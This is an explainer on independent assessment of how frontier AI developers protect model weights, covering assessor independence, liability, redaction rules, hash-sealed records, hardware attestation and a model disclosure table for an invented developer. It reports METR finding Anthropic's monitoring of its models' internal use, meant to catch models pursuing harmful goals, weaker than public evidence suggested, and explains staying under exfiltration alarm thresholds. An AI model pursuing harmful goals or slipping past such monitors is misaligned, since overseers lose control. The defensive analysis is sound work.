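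Organisations such as Irregular, METR and the UK AI Security Institute now evaluate frontier models. Their best-known published work measures what a model can do, including whether it can hack a simulated network. This experience is useful, but it doesn't show whether they could judge how well a developer protects its own servers. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give deeper access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish.

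Disclosure of ties is patchy. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on the company's website, discloses that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report. The connection doesn't prove bias, since the people who know enough to write a standard are often the ones who know enough to test against it. But a testing company gains if the standard calls for more testing. Anyone relying on an assessor's verdict should also know what share of its income comes from the developer, whether it sells the developer anything else, and which of its staff used to work there.

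### Safeguards, and how well they have worked elsewhere

The best evidence for not letting developers choose who judges their results comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with about 470 factories. In one group, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

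The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the appointment alone. Repeating a six-month attack is also harder than remeasuring a chimney. Still, a similar system for AI would be simple to set up. The July FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, and Congress could fund assessors the same way and have the Commerce Department assign them. A second team could repeat part of each test, and the department could plant weaknesses to check how carefully the first team looked.

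Evidence from factory inspections supports rotating assessors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the same factory before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit. The drop on repeat visits might partly reflect real improvement, and a new assessor could spend weeks learning what the last one knew about an AI cluster. With so few qualified teams, it makes more sense to change the lead assessor and some of the testers every few years than to replace the whole firm. US law similarly requires listed companies to change the partner who leads their audit every five years but lets them keep the firm.

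Assessors should also control the scope of their assessments. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion was found to be missing. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the bank directly about the money. This is only one case, but it shows how an experienced firm can miss a huge problem by checking only what the client shows it. An assessor who accepts a developer's register without searching for other copies makes the same mistake. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to describe any material limit on their access or scope. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight will still begin too late without truly independent checks and records made at the time. For weights, that means access logs that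 the developer's staff can't rewrite before the assessor arrives.

A right to publish disagreements protects an assessor that the developer wants to silence or replace. When a listed US company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit, and the departing auditor writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. This practice shows that such a rule is workable, but not how many bad audits it prevents. An assessor of an AI developer could publish only that it disagreed and which part of the claim it disputed, so that thieves would learn nothing useful.

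Liability is the hardest safeguard to design. The July FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier carelessly approved an unguarded research cluster, and thieves stole a model from it and used it to do a billion dollars of damage, the verifier would owe nothing, though it could lose its licence.

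Without this protection, the few qualified people might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt any firm in the field. Fear of lawsuits can also make verdicts worse. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that after Congress increased the liability of credit-rating agencies in 2010, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. An assessor who feared lawsuits might similarly refuse to call anything secure.

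But near-total immunity goes too far the other way. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they follow established best practice. A law could make assessors liable, up to some multiple of their fee, for factual statements they knew were false or never checked, such as a claim that they had searched every cluster or had no other business with the developer. It could still protect them from liability for misjudging whether a state would have breached the developer's security.

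## Showing protection without revealing the defences

A red-team report detailed enough to convince a sceptical outsider would also help a thief. It describes the routes the testers tried, how far they got, how long the defenders took to notice and which weaknesses remain unfixed. Publishing only "an independent firm tested our security and found it strong" protects those details but gives outsiders no way to check the claim. The developer has to decide who sees which parts of the evidence, and give people a reason to trust the parts they can't see.

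### How much secrecy is worth

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Keeping a design secret also prevents useful criticism of it. The makers of the MIFARE Classic chip, used in travel cards around the world, kept its cipher secret from 1994. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed they could recover a card's keys in seconds and copy the card. Cryptographers would probably have found the weakness years earlier if the design had been public.

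RAND's SL4 benchmark advises developers to treat the details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even if its design leaks but doesn't require anyone to publish the design. A company's network also differs from a cipher. Millions of people may use the same cipher, so many experts have reason to study it, and a user whose key leaks can quickly replace the key. Few outsiders will study one developer's research cluster unless they intend to steal from it, and rebuilding the cluster after its design leaks could take months.

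A developer should keep the design of its defences secret but not depend on that secrecy. If testers receive the full design and still fail, that is evidence that the protection doesn't depend on a thief not knowing it. If the testers didn't receive the design, the developer should list secrecy among the assumptions of its protection claim. That assumption is weak against a state, which can recruit somebody who helped build the system.

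### What to release, and to whom

| Information | How it could help a thief | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| The protection claim and the standard used | Very little, though it shows which attackers the developer doesn't claim to stop | Everyone |
| Scope, dates and tester | Little once the test is over; exact locations help with physical attacks | Everyone, after the test and without locations |
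| Number and severity of findings | Open severe findings invite an attack | Everyone, as yearly totals after repair; regulator and assessor at any time |
| Time to detection and repair | Shows how long a thief has | Everyone, as a broad range; regulator, assessor and a few large customers in full |
| Architecture, open weaknesses and monitoring thresholds | Shows where to attack and how to stay unnoticed | Staff who need it, the testers and the assessor, on the developer's premises |

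Monitoring thresholds belong in the most secret tier because a thief who knows them can stay below them. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account sends out more than 1 GB in a day. A thief who knows this can send 0.9 GB a day and collect the 62.5 GB in the example protection claim in ten weeks. Without knowing the threshold, the thief would have to go much more slowly or risk setting off the alarm.

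Harmless facts can also become revealing in combination. If a developer publishes its number of unresolved severe findings every month, and the number rises from zero to one just after it opens a data centre, an attacker knows to look for the flaw there. A yearly total would hide the connection. The developer may also need to leave the size of the smallest useful copy of the model out of the claim, since it gives competitors a clue to the model's full size.

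### Letting a few people read the full report

Cloud companies already show different versions of their evidence to different readers. An auditor who has examined a company's controls can report in two forms under standards from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A SOC 2 report describes the system, the auditor's tests and their results, and usually goes only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion without the tests and results, and anyone may read it.

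An AI developer could likewise publish an attestation, a signed statement of what the assessor checked and concluded, and restrict the report behind it. The attestation shows that a named assessor has put their reputation behind the conclusion. It misleads readers if its wording is more favourable than the report's. For example, a SOC 2 auditor can give a clean overall opinion while listing controls that failed, and someone who reads only the public SOC 3 report won't see that list. An attestation about model weights should repeat the protection claim word for word, give the number of tests registered in advance, and state whether any of them refuted the claim.

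A restricted report is more likely to leak as more people read it. If each reader has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten readers and 99 percent with 500. A report for hundreds of business customers should therefore leave out anything that would be dangerous if it became public.

A developer could instead give everything to a regulator and nothing to the public. The regulator can ask follow-up questions and compare developers. Everyone else learns only that the regulator hasn't objected, perhaps because it is satisfied or because nobody there has read the report. Outsiders would learn a little more from yearly totals, like those for mock attacks on nuclear plants. A regulator that holds reports from every developer is also an attractive target. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and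 Exchange Commission and stole unpublished company announcements, which traders used to make money.

Delayed publication gives outsiders the most detail. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. Other experts can then check the account and look for the same fault elsewhere. But a flaw in a building or a chip could take years to fix, and if publication had to wait for the repair, a developer could avoid publishing by never declaring the repair finished. The developer should therefore set a publication date before the test and postpone it only with the assessor's agreement. Even an old report can reveal lasting habits, such as how the security team investigates alerts, so the assessor should check the text before release.

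### Sealed records, hardware checks and prizes

A developer can prove that it hasn't altered a secret document by publishing the document's cryptographic fingerprint. A program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. Before a test, the developer could publish the fingerprint of a file containing the test plan and the results that would refute its claim. An assessor who later opens the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

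The sealed file also needs a long random number. Without it, anyone could work out a short text by computing the fingerprint of each guess and seeing which one matched. If the file contained only "the testers succeeded" or "the testers failed", two guesses would be enough.

The developer can also fingerprint each page separately, list the fingerprints, and publish a fingerprint of that list. It can later release one page along with the list, which proves that the page belonged to the original report without exposing the others. Each page needs its own random number for the same reason.

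A matching fingerprint proves that the text hasn't changed since the developer sealed it, but the text may have been false from the start. A dishonest developer could also seal both a favourable and an unfavourable report, then open whichever suits it. To prevent this, the assessor should allow only one sealed record for each registered test and treat a refusal to open it as withheld evidence.

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. (Here a chip signs the statement, rather than an assessor as in the attestations described above.) The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer. The chip combines this number with a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the result with a secret key installed during manufacture. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved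 software.

Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It publishes the software for these servers, and an iPhone will send data only to a server that proves it is running a published version. An AI developer that wants to keep its code secret could show the code to an assessor and publish only its fingerprint. Outsiders would then have to trust the assessor's reading of the code.

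The check can confirm that a genuine chip is running approved software, but not that the software is safe. An approved interface that leaks one weight at a time would pass. The check also covers only the machines that respond to it, so it would miss a forgotten snapshot on another server. An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key can also make an unprotected machine appear protected. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract such keys from up-to-date Intel servers. The attack requires physical access, so a technician in a rented data centre could carry it out more easily than a distant hacker.

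A developer can also build a replica of part of its system, put dummy weights inside and offer a prize to anyone who extracts them. Apple lets researchers run its Private Cloud Compute software on a Mac and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. A winner proves that the replica has a weakness, which the real system probably shares.

An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, since perhaps nobody skilled tried. Other buyers may also offer more. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys unpublished software flaws, offered up to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones, so someone who could win a $1 million prize might prefer to sell the same discovery elsewhere. A replica also has no employees to trick and no forgotten accounts, and a faithful one reveals the design to everyone. A prize therefore suits a single component whose design the developer can safely publish, such as the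 hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

### California's redaction clause

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

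Suppose a developer's framework promised that an outside team would attack the research cluster every nine months. The published version could black out "nine" and add a note that the missing word concerns the timing of tests, and that knowing the timing would help an attacker. Readers would still know that the developer had promised regular attacks on that cluster. But the clause gives developers one more reason to write vaguely, because a developer that promises only "regular testing" from the beginning has no redaction to justify and no unredacted text to keep.

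The law also doesn't require anyone to approve redactions in advance, and it gives readers, such as customers or journalists, no way to request a review. The Attorney General could sue on the grounds that a redaction wasn't necessary, but would first need a reason to suspect this, perhaps from an employee. A public records request wouldn't help either, because the developer holds the unredacted text, and the law exempts the incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports that the state receives.

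Keeping the original for five years would let investigators check, after a theft, whether the developer had hidden a known weakness. However, the clause doesn't require proof that the retained text is the original. Publishing the original's fingerprint alongside the redacted version would provide that proof with almost no effort. California could also let an independent reviewer read the unredacted text and publish a short opinion on whether each redaction was justified.

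### What METR read and the public did not

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much a redaction can hide. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with redactions, but METR received the internal version. The report assesses the risk that Anthropic's own models will pursue harmful goals, and an appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of models and blocks dangerous actions.

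In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the redacted report could have reached the same verdict but put too much trust in monitoring, one of the safeguards that supported it.

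METR's review concerned misalignment rather than theft, but a developer's evidence about weight security could mislead in the same way. Examples of what monitoring misses are useful to thieves, so developers have a good reason to withhold them. But these examples are also some of the best evidence of how well the monitoring works, so the public evidence is likely to look better than the full evidence, even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone. METR's review partly corrected this by disclosing that the full evidence looked worse, without publishing the examples.

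Anthropic could have prevented the correction, because it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Over many reviews, a veto could still distort what the public reads, as could a developer's publishing only its favourable test reports.

METR had better terms for a longer assessment it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found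 most informative. Readers still received METR's central estimate, its range of uncertainty and a warning that they couldn't check much of the reasoning.

That assessment also showed how a company can give a true answer that hides how close it is to a limit. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

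The claim "testers removed less than the limit" is true whether they got out 1 GB or 62 GB of data, so readers can't tell how close the testers came to the limit. An attestation should therefore give the amount removed as a broad range, such as "less than a quarter of the limit". Readers can then judge the margin without learning how the testers got the data out.

A reviewer can also state whether the redacted material is important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar sentence would suit a report on weight security, provided the developer could not change it.

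Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to any reliance on opaque expert judgement. She argues that it can't provide a basis for safety standards, and that auditors have little to verify while companies make few structured claims that evidence could clearly refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled method of measurement. Theft has a clearer outcome, but her objection still applies to questions such as how good the testers were or whether the monitoring would catch a patient thief. Other assessors can't learn from reasoning that stays secret or find its mistakes, which is a strong argument for eventually publishing old reports.

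### Reviewers as a way in

Giving outsiders the full evidence gives attackers another way to steal it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the UK defence think tank RUSI, sorts the risks of outside evaluation into seven categories. An attacker might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, bypass its safety controls or steal an evaluator's login. Someone might also expose information by accident, or an account might stay active after the work ends.

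Meta's 2023 leak began when the company gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the paper's other examples don't involve evaluating AI models. In one, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to reach its customers' data. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The paper, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts and doesn't cover access by government regulators.

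Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

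The more access reviewers have, the more a developer stands to lose if that access is misused. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems. Such access can make a review much better, but anyone who steals a reviewer's login then has the same access as an employee. A developer should therefore count reviewers among the insiders named in its protection claim.

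The deepest level of access in the RUSI paper covers both the model's weights and the documents that describe how the developer protects them. An assessor of weight security needs those documents but, unlike an evaluator who studies the model itself, can work with dummy weights. The developer should therefore give the assessor no access to the real weights.

The paper bases its safeguards on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. For a security assessor, this could mean reading the architecture on the developer's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, with an account that closes automatically on the last day. A firm that assesses five developers should never store their reports together, because a thief could otherwise steal all five in one break-in.

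When the assessor works on the developer's premises, the developer could watch which files they open and guess the verdict. The contract should forbid such monitoring, except when the security team has specific grounds to suspect theft. The assessor should also keep their notes on an encrypted computer that the developer stores but can't unlock.

### A model disclosure

Larkmoor AI, an invented developer, makes the example protection claim for 2027. It publishes this page on 30 June, after its outside testers have finished and it has repaired the worst faults. Readers of the "restricted" column also see everything public, and the assessor can read all three columns.

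| Subject | Public | Restricted to the regulator and ten named readers | Withheld; the assessor reads it on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Until 31 December 2027, neither ten professionals with $1 million and six months, nor one employee or contractor with a researcher's access, can take a useful copy of the weights. We make no claim about states, or about two insiders who work together. | The smallest useful copy is 62.5 GB; calculation attached | Nothing |
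| Standard | RAND's SL3 benchmark, with two measures missing | The missing measures and what replaces them | Detailed design of the replacements |
| Copies | The tests covered every copy on our register. The assessor searched for others and found none. | Number of copies and their purposes | Locations and the full register |
| Tests | Ten outside testers attacked from 4 January to 26 March, and we held one insider exercise. We registered both in advance. | Testers' starting access and any help they received | Step-by-step logs |
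| Result | No test refuted the claim. At the testers' pace, six months would yield less than a quarter of a useful copy. | 1.8 GB left in the last four weeks; projected total of 8.1 GB in six months | The connection the testers used |
| Findings | Two severe findings, both repaired and retested | 12 lesser findings, with repair dates | Exact location of each open weakness |
| Detection | Defenders noticed data leaving in less than two weeks. | First alert after six days; connection closed on the seventh | Alert thresholds and rules |
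| Assessor's opinion | I am about 70 percent confident that the claim is true. The withheld evidence makes me less confident in the monitoring than the public evidence would. Larkmoor refused none of my requests and could not edit this opinion. | Full reasoning, and the assessor's estimate of the testers' skill | Notes on open weaknesses |
| Redactions | We have withheld details that would help an attacker or reveal the model's size. The full report's fingerprint is on our website, and we will publish an edited version by 30 June 2028 unless the assessor agrees to a delay. | A reason for each redaction | The unredacted report, which we will keep for five years |
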